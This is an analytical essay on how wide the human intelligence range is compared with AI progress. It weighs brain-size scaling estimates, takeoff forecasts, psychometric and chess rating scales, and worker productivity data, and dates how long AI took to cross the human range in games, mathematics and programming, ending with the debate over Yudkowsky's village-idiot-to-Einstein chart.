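In their original form, the brain estimates put the best person one to two orders of magnitude above the median, while the AI results put the gap at five to six and a half. At one order of magnitude a year, AI would cross that gap in one to two years on the brain estimates and in five to six and a half years on the AI results. The full human range is wider, because it also includes people below the median. From an IQ of 55, three SD below average, to the top is 9.5 SD, which would take 1.6 to 3.2 orders of magnitude at Greenblatt's brain rates and 8 to 9.5 at the exam rates, if those rates hold that far below average.

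### Why the brain figures are probably too high

Greenblatt's 0.3 is a correlation across the population, but the calculation requires a causal effect. Greenblatt acknowledges that ageing both shrinks brains and lowers scores, and that people with fewer harmful mutations may have brains that are larger and also better in other ways.

Sibling comparisons and genetic methods give a smaller effect of brain volume, between 0.2 and 0.3 IQ points for each extra 1%. At that rate, a brain ten times larger adds about 46 to 69 points, or 3.1 to 4.6 SD, instead of 6. If data grows with size, ten times the compute adds 1.5 to 2.3 SD, so reaching 6.5 SD would take about 3 to 4 orders of magnitude more compute. This is much closer to the results from AI exams and removes most of the apparent conflict between the evidence from brains and the evidence from machines.

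The remaining problems are harder to correct, because it isn't clear how much each one matters. The most serious is extrapolation. Scans cover brains that differ in volume by a factor of about 1.8. Greenblatt's calculation extends the trend over a factor of ten, or 20 SD of brain size, although the largest brain among all living people should be only about 6 SD above average. A brain ten times the average size would have a volume of nearly 12 litres. Nobody knows whether the 200th 1% increase in size would help as much as the first. The trend already fails for chimpanzees, whose brains are half the size of the smallest human brains scanned, so it may also fail for brains far larger than any human's.

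The calculations also have to treat every other cause of differences in intelligence as a difference in brain size. Under the multiplying version of tickybob's model, one SD of intelligence equals a doubling of neurons (1.17 to the power 4.47 is 2.0). Someone with a rare mutation that lowers IQ by 15 points therefore counts as having lost half their neurons, though they may have lost none. A commenter on Millidge's post compared people's brains to AI models trained with slightly random settings, on chips that each make different multiplication errors. Comparing such models would reveal little about the effect of size, even if size mattered a lot.

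Training also matters. A commenter told tickybob that a language model has the same number of neurons before and after training, though its abilities go from nothing to very high. The commenter expected most of the difference between people to come from how genes and experience connect their neurons. If that is right, the number 96 measures how badly neuron count predicts intelligence, and developers who could improve the connections directly would need far less than 9,000 times the compute. Effective compute partly allows for this, because it counts better algorithms as extra computation. But nobody knows how many orders of magnitude of effective compute a given improvement in the brain's wiring would equal.

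The treatment of data has the opposite bias. A person with a large brain doesn't live longer or read ten times as many books, so the link between brain size and IQ shows the effect of extra size with about the same experience. Cutting 6 SD to 3 accounts for the computing power needed to train on ten times as much data, but not for what the model would learn from it. Greenblatt recognises that larger models benefit from extra data in a way that larger brains do not. The true figure should be higher than 3 SD, though not necessarily by much, and the same applies to the earlier estimate of 1.5 to 2.3 SD.

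Even the assumption of equal experience is shaky. In the discussion of Millidge's post, a parent described an eight-year-old who thinks about mathematics all the time and interrupted a dinner conversation to report a discovery about exponents. Such a child gets far more mathematical practice than one who thinks about people. Millidge replied, correctly, that some general intelligence is independent of such interests, but these calculations would still count the child's extra practice as extra brain size.

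On balance, the AI results deserve more weight, as Greenblatt says, because they measure what forecasters want to know. But they come from a handful of models and tests, and the models were learning from human-written text. The gains might shrink above the human level, where there is less to copy, or they might grow. Greenblatt expects returns to move closer to the brain's curve once AI is far better than people.

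### How takeoff forecasts use the human range

Takeoff forecasts estimate how quickly AI will go from useful to transformative. The best-known forecast that uses brain size is Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Davidson estimated how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. His best guess was 4 orders of magnitude, though he considered anything from 1 to 8 plausible.

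Davidson used brain size as one of several kinds of evidence. He assumed that a 10% larger brain adds about 5 IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would add about 120, which seemed to him enough to go from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. A model ten times larger needs a hundred times the compute, so the gap would be 2 orders of magnitude. If a brain ten times larger needs only ten times the compute, because it learns from the same lifetime of experience, the gap would be 1 order of magnitude.

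Progress in language models suggested a wider gap. GPT-3 used about 300 times the compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that going from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them might take two more improvements of that size, or about 5 orders of magnitude. He found a gap much above 5 orders of magnitude hard to reconcile with how IQ rises with brain size, so the brain evidence mainly counted against higher estimates.

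An effect of five IQ points for a 10% larger brain is too large. It is at the top of the range that survey data support and about twice the causal estimates. With half the effect, a brain would have to be 100 times larger to gain 120 points, and the gap in compute would be 4 orders of magnitude, the same as Davidson's overall guess. In a simple version of his model without help from AI, crossing that gap takes about 8 years. AI that speeds up research and economic growth shortens this to about 5 years, and the median over many simulations with different assumptions is 3 years.

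Scott Alexander put the brain argument more boldly in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that dull people can perhaps do 20% of jobs, and that the compute difference between dull and smart people, judging by brain size and neuron number, is under one order of magnitude. Human brains do differ in size by less than an order of magnitude, but size is a minor reason why some people are smarter than others, so this figure does not show how much extra compute would give a machine the same advantage.

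Newer forecasts have mostly moved away from brains. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives credit to earlier forecasts based on the brain's computing power, some of which have held up well. But those forecasts used the power of a whole brain to predict when AI would reach human level, and didn't use differences between people to predict how long it would stay within the human range. The project prefers to extrapolate from AI's results on coding tasks, particularly the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

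The project defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. A wider human range therefore puts superintelligence further away. In a profession of two million, the best person is about 5 SD above the median, so the AI would have to be about 10 SD better than that person. That takes about 8 orders of magnitude of effective compute if each tenfold increase adds 1.2 SD, and a little over 3 if it adds 3 SD.

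The model also assumes that AI gains a fixed number of SD in research taste for each doubling of effective compute. Research taste is the project's term for the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, measured in SD above the median human researcher. Greenblatt tried to estimate this same gain per doubling, and the forecast for the time from automated coding to superintelligence is very sensitive to it. The project warns that many of its parameter values are intuitive guesses.

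Its later updates rely even more on direct observation. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate the compute needed to automate coding: how much AI already speeds up programmers at AI companies, and how fast the companies' revenue is growing. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected an AI that would make the best human researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main reason was an estimate from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. That forecast doesn't use brain size, but it still depends on the gap between a median researcher and the best one, which has to be estimated from what people achieve.

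## How far apart people are in measured performance

Forecasters who convert brains or computing power into ability usually end up with IQ points or standard deviations. These units measure how rare a level of ability is, not how much more a person at that level can do than other people, which is what the narrow-range claim is about.

At the start of *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), David Wechsler, who created the Wechsler IQ tests, asked how far apart the most and least able people really are. He wrote that comparing average people with an Einstein, a Pasteur or a Shakespeare makes the range of human abilities look almost limitless. IQ scores can't be used to answer this question because of a scoring convention that, as a commenter on tickybob's post noted, goes back to Wechsler's own work.

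### Why IQ cannot settle the question

IQ test publishers rank a large sample of people and assign scores so that they form a bell curve. Someone who does better than 91% of the sample gets about 120, and someone who does better than 99.6% gets about 140. The second person would get the same score whether they solved two more problems than the first or twice as many. So a person who scores 140 isn't necessarily twice as far above average in anything people can do as a person who scores 120, even though their score is twice as many points above 100.

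Finishing places in a race also give only the order of the runners, not the gaps between them. Degrees Celsius have equal steps, so the gap between 10° and 20° equals the gap between 20° and 30°, but 20° is not twice as hot as 10° because the zero is arbitrary. Metres and kilograms have equal steps and a true zero, so we can say that one object is twice as long or as heavy as another.

IQ scores only rank people, although they look like a scale with equal steps. Comparing the gap between two adults with the gap between a child and an adult requires equal steps, and saying that one person is ten times as good as another also requires a true zero.

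### Questions and people on one scale

In the same discussion, niplav suggested measuring people by the difficulty of the tasks they have a 50% chance of solving. Test designers have long done this with a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, which gives each question a difficulty and each person an ability in the same units. When the two are equal, the person has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

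The Woodcock-Johnson tests, an American battery covering reasoning, vocabulary, memory and speed, use such a scale. Its units are W points, and the average 10-year-old scores 500. Each 10 points by which a person's ability exceeds a question's difficulty triples the odds of success:

odds of success = 3^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 10)

Someone 10 points above a question's difficulty has a 75% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 90% at 20 points above and 25% at 10 points below.

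The designers work out the difficulties from people who get exactly one of two questions right. If 75 out of 100 such people got A right and 25 got B right, A is 10 points easier. In the model, this split is the same among weak and strong test-takers, so designers can link questions for small children to questions for adults through a chain of overlapping ones. *Assessment Service Bulletin Number I*, on the fourth edition, describes pools of 100 to 600 questions that the designers calibrated on 2,500 to 25,000 people. According to *WJ V Technical Abstract* (LaForte, Dailey and McGrew, 2025), the fifth edition also uses Rasch's method, and its norms come from 5,837 people aged from 3 to over 90.

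This makes it possible to compare differences between adults with growth from childhood. McArdle, Ferrer-Caja and colleagues (2002), in *Comparative Longitudinal Structural Analyses of the Growth and Decline of Multiple Intellectual Abilities*, analysed 1,193 people aged 2 to 95 who had taken an earlier edition of the test twice, typically about two years apart. They fitted a curve of growth and decline for each ability. In the table, the growth column is their yearly rate multiplied by 17 years, and the adult column is the range from three SD below the average to three SD above it at the age when the ability peaks.

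| Ability | Peak age | Growth from age 2 to 19 (W points) | Adult range (W points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, average of seven abilities | 26 | 68 | 52 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 23 | 94 | 80 |
| Vocabulary | 36 | 119 | 111 |
| Processing speed | 25 | 112 | 67 |
| Mathematics | 29 | 165 | 107 |

The range that covers nearly all adults is therefore 60% to 93% as wide as the gain an average child makes between ages 2 and 19. The overall score varies less than most single abilities because people's strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out.

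Norms from the fourth edition are similar. *WJ-IV W_score functions*, an unsigned spreadsheet of formulas fitted to that edition's manual, gives an adult average of 520 and an SD of 10.5. An adult with an IQ of 55 would score about 488, the average for an 8-year-old, and one with an IQ of 145 would score about 552. On a question that an average adult gets right half the time, they would have a 3% and a 97% chance of answering correctly, respectively.

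The figures for small children are the least reliable. Few of the youngest children in the study by McArdle and colleagues took all seven parts, and the two editions differ on 5-year-olds, who are 45 points below the adult peak on the older curve and 68 points below the adult average in the newer norms.

The differences among adults are clearly not small compared with the difference between a toddler and an adult. So if the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point on Yudkowsky's line, an average toddler has to be close to them too. That isn't absurd, since a two-year-old already uses words and no chimpanzee talks.

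The spreadsheet wrongly treats W scores as having a true zero, like temperatures in kelvin. The scale's 500 point is arbitrary, so a score of 550 is not 10% more ability than 500, just as 22°C is not 10% hotter than 20°C. The scale also has no bottom, so it can't show how much room there is below a two-year-old. Its steps are equal only by the sensible convention of counting equal ratios of odds as equal differences in ability.

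### Chess ratings

Chess ratings use nearly the same mathematics, with an opponent in place of a question. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

Under chess's Elo formula, a player with a 200-point rating lead is expected to score 76% against an opponent. The expected score rises to 91% with a 400-point lead and 99% with an 800-point lead. AI Impacts puts a beginner at about 800 and a world champion at about 2800. A ladder of eleven players could span that range, with each expected to score about three quarters of the available points against the one below. The formula predicts that the beginner would score one point in 100,000 games against the champion, but nobody has tested this in actual games.

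Much of that 2,000-point gap comes from training. Every champion was once a beginner, so the gap can't measure how much people differ in natural ability, and it would be a bad guide to the range among people with equal practice. But it is the right measure for the crossing time in chess, because a program that starts at a beginner's level has to gain all 2,000 points, whatever the cause of the gap. Chess programs took decades to do it.

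The size of a rating gap also depends on what counts as one contest. If the better of two players wins 60% of games and there are no draws, their ratings should be about 70 points apart. If the same two players only met in 25-game matches, the better one would win about 85% of the matches, and ratings based on matches would put them almost 300 points apart, even though their skill would be the same.

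### What workers produce

Counting what people produce gives a scale with a true zero. In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) estimated the standard deviation of employees' output as a percentage of the average. It was about 19% in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs, and considerably higher in sales. They corrected for noisy measurement, which makes workers look more different than they are. They also corrected for employers screening out weak workers, which makes those who remain look more alike.

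In low-complexity jobs, a worker one standard deviation (SD) above the average produces about one and a half times as much as a worker one SD below it. The ratio is nearly two in medium-complexity jobs and nearly three in high-complexity jobs. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*, a later review by Schmidt and Hunter, uses the term "superior worker" for someone one SD above the average, who does better than 84% of the others.

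*How much does performance differ between people?*, by Daniel and Todd, compares fields by the share of all output that comes from the top 1% of people. If everyone produced the same amount, that share would be 1%. The paper gives 3% to 3.7% for jobs such as cook or mail carrier, which seems to be a mistake, because the SDs from Hunter and colleagues imply half that. In a bell curve, the top 1% average 2.67 SD above the mean, so with an SD of 32% they produce 1.85 times the average, or 1.85% of all output. The table uses the recalculated values for the two kinds of job and the paper's figures for the rest.

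| Field | Share of the total from the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Output in low-complexity jobs | 1.5% |
| Output in medium-complexity jobs | 1.9% |
| Papers by scientists with long careers | 4.0% |
| Citations of those scientists | about 7% |
| World income, 2005 | 21% |
| Market value of start-ups funded by Y Combinator | over 80% |

The figures for scientists come from curves fitted to the data, and they leave out the many people who publish a paper or two and then quit research. Including these people would make the top 1% look more exceptional. More generally, Daniel and Todd found that the more select a group is, the more unequal its members tend to be.

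The evidence for programmers is poor. People often claim that the best are ten times as productive as the average, and a Google executive reportedly put the difference in value at 300 times, but neither number comes with a study. Daniel and Todd accept the weaker claim that some software engineers have ten times the output of others. If programmers vary as much as other workers in complex jobs, with an SD of 48%, and their output is log-normal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), then a programmer at the 99th percentile produces about eight times as much as one at the 1st. Under the same assumptions, a programmer with ten times the average output would be rarer than one in a million. A tenfold difference is therefore roughly right between the best and worst programmers, but probably too large between the best and the average.

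### How tasks magnify small differences

A large gap in output can come from a small gap in ability. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary of Daniel and Todd's review by the careers-advice website 80,000 Hours, describes several ways this happens. Output may depend on several abilities multiplied together, so being somewhat better at each one produces a large lead. Success may also lead to more success, as when researchers cite papers that are already widely cited. Luck also accounts for some people's success.

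Long tasks are another cause of large differences in performance. If a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 99% of the time completes 61% of jobs, while one who gets each step right 95% of the time completes 8%. A gap of four percentage points per step makes the first worker almost eight times as productive. Economists call this kind of work O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

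Some people are consistently better at research, though by less than their citation counts suggest, since luck and popularity also affect citations. Scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict how much mathematicians later publish. 80,000 Hours also cites a study in which scientists' early work predicted their lifetime publications even after allowing for luck.

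Small differences in reliability can produce large differences in output, which makes the human range look wide but is a reason to expect AI to cross it quickly. If the best workers finish eight times as many long jobs because they make slightly fewer mistakes, a machine that became slightly more reliable would get the same increase. The speed of the crossing would depend on how hard those mistakes are to remove, which output figures don't measure.

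### How much space is there below?

AI Impacts concludes that the human range is large relative to the space below it. Its researchers argue that on most tasks people's performance goes down to zero, and that there seem to be people at every level between complete incapacity and the world's best. They also argue that the best are many times better than the mediocre, citing William Shockley's 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. They infer from such ratios that the distance from mediocre to genius is many times larger than the distance from nothing to mediocre.

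This inference is wrong for ordinary jobs. In the table, the top 1% of workers perform only 50% above the average in low-complexity jobs and 85% above it in medium-complexity jobs. The inference does better for scientists, among whom the top 1% have four times the average number of papers and seven times the average number of citations.

A mouse, most adults and a doctoral student a month away from a first result have all published nothing, so counting papers gives them all the same score of zero. The count therefore leaves out all the gains in ability needed to produce a first paper, which are presumably most of the distance an AI has to travel.

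The ratio between two people's scores depends on where the test's scale puts zero. One example is the Putnam competition, a six-hour mathematics exam for undergraduates in North America. The Mathematical Association of America, which runs the exam, reported in *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) that 4,335 students took part in December 2025, with a top score of 110 out of 120, an average of about 10 and a median of 2. The winner thus scored 55 times as much as the median contestant, who was probably far better at mathematics than most people. If the organisers had added twenty easy problems worth ten points each, and everyone had solved them, the same two students would have scored 310 and 202, a ratio of about 1.5.

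AI Impacts acknowledges that such large multipliers may not be common, and may come from learning or from traits other than general ability. With those reservations, its evidence shows that people's performance varies widely on difficult work. It doesn't show that the human range is wide compared with the range of performance below it, because nobody has a scale for difficult work that starts at the lowest level.

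## How long AI has taken to cross the human range

AI has already gone from bad to excellent at several human tasks, and the dates test the narrow-range claim more directly than evidence about brains does. If the claim holds for a task, AI should spend a long time below the weakest people, then pass the best people soon after it matches the weakest.

### Games and photographs

AI Impacts compiled the first record of how long AI took to cross the human range. Chess programs took about forty years to improve from a rating of 1300 to the world champion's 2800. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the distance from beginner to top professional. Checkers took about forty years, from a 1952 program that could challenge a respectable amateur to Chinook, which in 1994 beat the second-highest-rated player in history. On the quiz show Jeopardy!, IBM's Watson took only two or three years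 to cross the top of the range, from the level of the weaker champions to beating Ken Jennings in 2011. AI Impacts guessed that crossing the whole range took at least ten years.

In 2020 the project's researchers reviewed the cases again, added new ones, and dated both the period before AI reached the level of a weak human and the period in which it crossed the human range.

| Task | Weak human | Best human | Years below the weak human | Crossing time in years |
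|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner rated 800 (1957) | Highest-rated player ever (2006) | About 0 | 49 |
| Checkers | Beginner (about 1956) | Leading player (1994) | About 4 | 38 |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) | Top-ranked player (2017) | Under 19 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Someone new to the game (1998) | Strong professional (2018) | About 0 | About 20 |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained volunteers (2012) | One trained person (2015) | Over 14 | 3 |

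The dates for chess depend on judgment calls. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the end of the crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, higher than any human has ever held. It does not use Deep Blue's 1997 win over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, because one match does not prove a higher rating. The start date is less certain, because the 1957 rating of 800 comes from a graph without sources.

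AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates beginner-level play in checkers to about 1956, or 1961 at the latest. Arthur Samuel's program won one game against Robert Nealey in 1962. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, people came to exaggerate that win, and many wrongly concluded that checkers was solved. In 1990, the program Chinook still lost a 14-game exhibition, with one loss and 13 draws, to Marion Tinsley, who lost only five games between 1950 and 1992.

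*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the end of the crossing to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Scott Alexander had used Go as an example of a fast crossing. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that in 1997 the best Go program beat an 11-year-old only with a large handicap in its favour, and that as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Go programs thus spent decades at amateur level and then about half a year at professional level.

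The StarCraft figure is the least certain. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa 2020) bases the start of the crossing on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The start and end also come from different games, since the 1998 programs played the original StarCraft and DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II. AlphaStar's opponent seems to have ranked 13th on that year's professional circuit, so the program may not have reached the top of the human range.

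AI crossed the human range quickly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs where a player gets five guesses at what each one shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports error rates of 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%, for five people without training. The best human error rate, 5.1%, came from one person who had learned many of the categories. The best program's error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015. Measuring from the weakest volunteer instead of the median one would lengthen the crossing to between three and five years. Nobody competes seriously at labelling photographs, so a very gifted and practised person might have stayed ahead of the programs for longer.

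AI progressed more slowly at detecting eye damage in photographs of the retina. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, programs started just below the level of an individual expert but still took around ten years to reach it.

In chess and StarCraft, AI spent no time below the human range and decades inside it, the opposite of what the narrow-range claim predicts. ImageNet fits the claim, since AI spent more than 14 years below the human range and three years inside it.

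Alexander suggests an explanation for the difference. He compares the brain to an expensive gaming computer that a child's parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft. To do arithmetic, the child has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Playing chess may be similarly awkward for a brain that evolved for other things, so a beginner plays about as badly as possible. A machine can match that beginner at once and then has almost the whole game left to learn. Evolution prepared everyone to recognise objects, so even unpractised people are good at it, and machines take a long time to match them.

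Self-driving cars made Alexander doubt the idea. Driving also uses abilities that evolution gave us, but in 2017 the cars seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers.

Robots are a better fit. When AI Impacts wrote its first record, robots were clumsy and slow, and the roboticist Aaron Dollar estimated that twenty years of work on grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a commentator's running log of AI milestones, has a July 2026 entry for Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which it lists as controlling a humanoid's whole body and using several fingers skillfully. Dexterity has no equivalent of a chess rating, so it's hard to date when robots entered the human range. They clearly spent decades below it, but it is not yet known how long they will take to cross it.

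### Mathematics, from school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Language models crossed the human range much faster than the game programs did. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* lists two human baselines for MATH, a test made of problems from American school contests: 40% for a computer science doctoral student and 90% for someone who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2021 the best language models solved under 7%. Google's Minerva passed the student in June 2022 with about 50%, and OpenAI's o1 passed the medallist a little over two years later, in September 2024, with about 95%. However, a doctoral student is not a weak human, and each baseline comes from just one person.

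The Olympiad itself is harder. Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level in 2024, and Nature published the result in November 2025, according to the timeline kept by the project behind Lean, a programming language for checking proofs by computer. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level. None of them solved problem 6, according to *hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Roughly the top tenth of contestants win gold, and all contestants are school pupils, so a gold-level program was still far from the best human mathematicians.

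AI reached the top of the range in autumn 2026. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a stronger solution on November 20. On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

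Alpöge found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model, according to a statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore shows that a good mathematician with Claude can do what no mathematician had managed in 167 years, but it doesn't show where Claude would rank by itself. OpenAI's results from October are better evidence of what a model can do alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) puts their number at 377, most of them from a single prompt.

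If the crossing ended in autumn 2026, AI took a bit over four years to get from the doctoral student's level to research that the best mathematicians had failed to do. Counting from the models of 2021, which failed nearly all the school problems, it took about five and a half years.

### Programming, and technical tests in general

AI crossed the human range in contest programming at a similar pace, taking about three and a half years. In February 2022 DeepMind reported that its AlphaCode system would have finished near the middle of the field on Codeforces, a website where programmers solve puzzles against the clock. In December 2024 OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of about 2,700 for its o3 model, which put it among the best few hundred people on the site. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the main contest for universities,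 where the best human team solved eleven. The range here runs from the median Codeforces contestant, who already programs for fun, to a team of three students sharing one computer.

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to estimate when AI crosses the human range on technical and scientific tests as a whole. It started with a scale by Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI that ranks AI models and tests together, based on which models pass which tests. It then added groups of people to the scale as if they were models.

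| Group | Score on the scale | Date the best models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist, such as a doctoral student in another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

On this scale the crossing takes just under five years, and the step from expert to top performer is as large as the distance from average human to expert. That would make the upper part of the human range very wide. But most groups have only two to four test results, and the top performers are the Olympiad medallist on MATH and the best player of a geography game. The average human also ranked above the experts until the researchers removed eight tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. The forecast of October 2027 extends a straight line from models no stronger than GPT-5, and in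 mathematics that date already looks too late.

### Years and effort

The time AI takes to cross the human range is the width of that range divided by the speed of AI progress. Language models may have crossed it in four or five years because the range is narrow, or because the field was moving very fast.

AI crossed the human range more slowly in chess. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* lists the best program on ordinary hardware for each year. In 1984 it was the Novag Super Constellation, rated 1631, on a 4 MHz chip. By 2005 Shredder 9, on a 1,200 MHz chip, had passed the best humans. Clock speed rose 300-fold in those 21 years, or about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

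Effective compute in language models has grown about tenfold a year, by the estimate used for the brain comparisons. It therefore grew more than 10,000-fold in the four and a bit years from the doctoral student to the results of autumn 2026. At the pace of chess hardware, that growth would have taken about 37 years. This figure is based on clock speed alone, and including better chip designs and better programs would lower it, but probably still to well over a decade. Much of the difference between chess and mathematics therefore comes from spending and the pace of research.

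The four orders of magnitude also agree fairly well with estimates based on AI models' performance on human exams, which put the best person alive five to six and a half orders of magnitude above the median. If that is right, crossing the human range takes a large increase in development effort, and AI crossed it quickly because companies invested resources at a rate no chess programmer ever did. If spending had stayed flat, the same progress would have depended on better algorithms alone and taken much longer.

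The resources AI needs to reach a given level also usually fall after the first system gets there. Readers of Slate Star Codex pointed out that the AlphaGo of 2016 ran on about 1,200 processors and 170 graphics chips, while the version that beat Ke Jie a year later ran on a single machine. Measuring the distance by what the first system used will therefore usually overstate it.

### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2025

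In 2025 an X user wrote that the biggest lesson of recent years was that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky answered, "I agree that I underestimated this distance", and put it down partly to youthful idealism. But he argued in his defense that AI had needed about five years for this stretch, less than 7% of its 75-year history. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, OpenAI models from 2024, and that he had won the one clear bet his peers made against him on this question.

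Yudkowsky probably meant his bet with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, about whether an AI would reach gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano had given it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Yudkowsky was closer, but neither expected it to happen, so the result is weak evidence for his view of the whole range.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, posted the exchange on the forum LessWrong. He called the village idiot claim "the most obvious example" of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being badly wrong about how AI would go, and complained that they had never publicly acknowledged it. Adam Scholl objected that the 2008 post was about how much room there is above Einstein, which nothing since then had changed. Shlegeris immediately conceded that he had been "sloppy" in reading the post as a claim about how long or how expensive the crossing would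 be.

The retraction turned out to be unnecessary. Yudkowsky joined the discussion and confirmed that Shlegeris had read the admission correctly. It was about the time AI took to go from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and the room above Einstein had never been in question. So Yudkowsky did concede the claim about speed, whatever the 2008 post meant.

Several people in the thread recalled how quickly AI was once predicted to improve. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky defined a fast rise as one that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades, though he was describing AI that makes itself far smarter than everyone else. Scott Alexander once illustrated the idea with an AI that was as smart as a cow on January 1 and by February 1 had proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. The Riemann hypothesis has now been proved, about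 four years after AI matched average people on technical tests.

Another reader had turned the 2008 drawing into a rough test. If GPT-2 (2019) was about as clever as a chimp and GPT-4 (2023) was past the village idiot, the drawing seemed to imply that an AI would reach Einstein's level within about a year of GPT-4. In mathematics, that took three years and eight months by the generous standard of the Riemann proof, nearly as long as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

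The 7% defence holds up better, but it needs a correction. Years are a poor measure of AI's progress because AI used very little computation in the early ones. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ calculations, so everything up to that point spans at most 23 orders of magnitude of raw computation. Five more years of tenfold annual growth would add five. Those five years would then make up roughly a sixth of the total, which is more than 7% but still a small part. Counting improvements in algorithms before 2020 would shrink the share again. The prediction that AI would cross the human range in days or months has failed.

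### The replies, judged by what followed

Some commenters thought the chart could still be right about intelligence and wrong only about language models. Thane Ruthenis argued that these models reached roughly human level quickly because they learn by predicting text that people wrote. Developers can easily collect ordinary people's writing from the internet, but it is very hard to collect enough text that shows how the cleverest people think, so progress then slows sharply. The slow crossing would then be due to a shortage of good examples and would not be evidence of how far apart people are.

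*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) argues that learning by imitation does not limit an AI to human ability. For example, someone who learns to predict the verdicts of a hundred doctors can average out their individual mistakes and do better than most of them. Yudkowsky has pointed out that predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A person can multiply two primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a reader has to factor the product to predict those primes.

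Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ruthenis that there was no slowdown to explain, because the length of tasks AI can complete had grown smoothly, if anything faster after GPT-4 than before. Ruthenis answered that this was the wrong thing to look at, because a model goes from knowing nothing to a roughly human level within one training run, and every step beyond that needs new research. A third commenter suggested that they agreed about the facts but were looking at different spans of time, which seems right.

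The record since then favours Greenblatt. Globaia charts the best models on Epoch's capability index, which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scored 122 in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. Across these four models, scores rose by about 6 points a year up to June 2024, 17 a year from then to August 2025, and 19 a year after that. Epoch sometimes revises the scores by a few points, which would not change the pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise reports a 30-point gain in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, and finds that tests that should have lasted years are exhausted in months.

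The slow first stretch gives Ruthenis some support, because it ended around the time developers began to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Imitation alone may well have been reaching its limits. But Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to be a poor substitute, and within months of the exchange that method had taken models past the best human results in contest programming. Human text also contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy.

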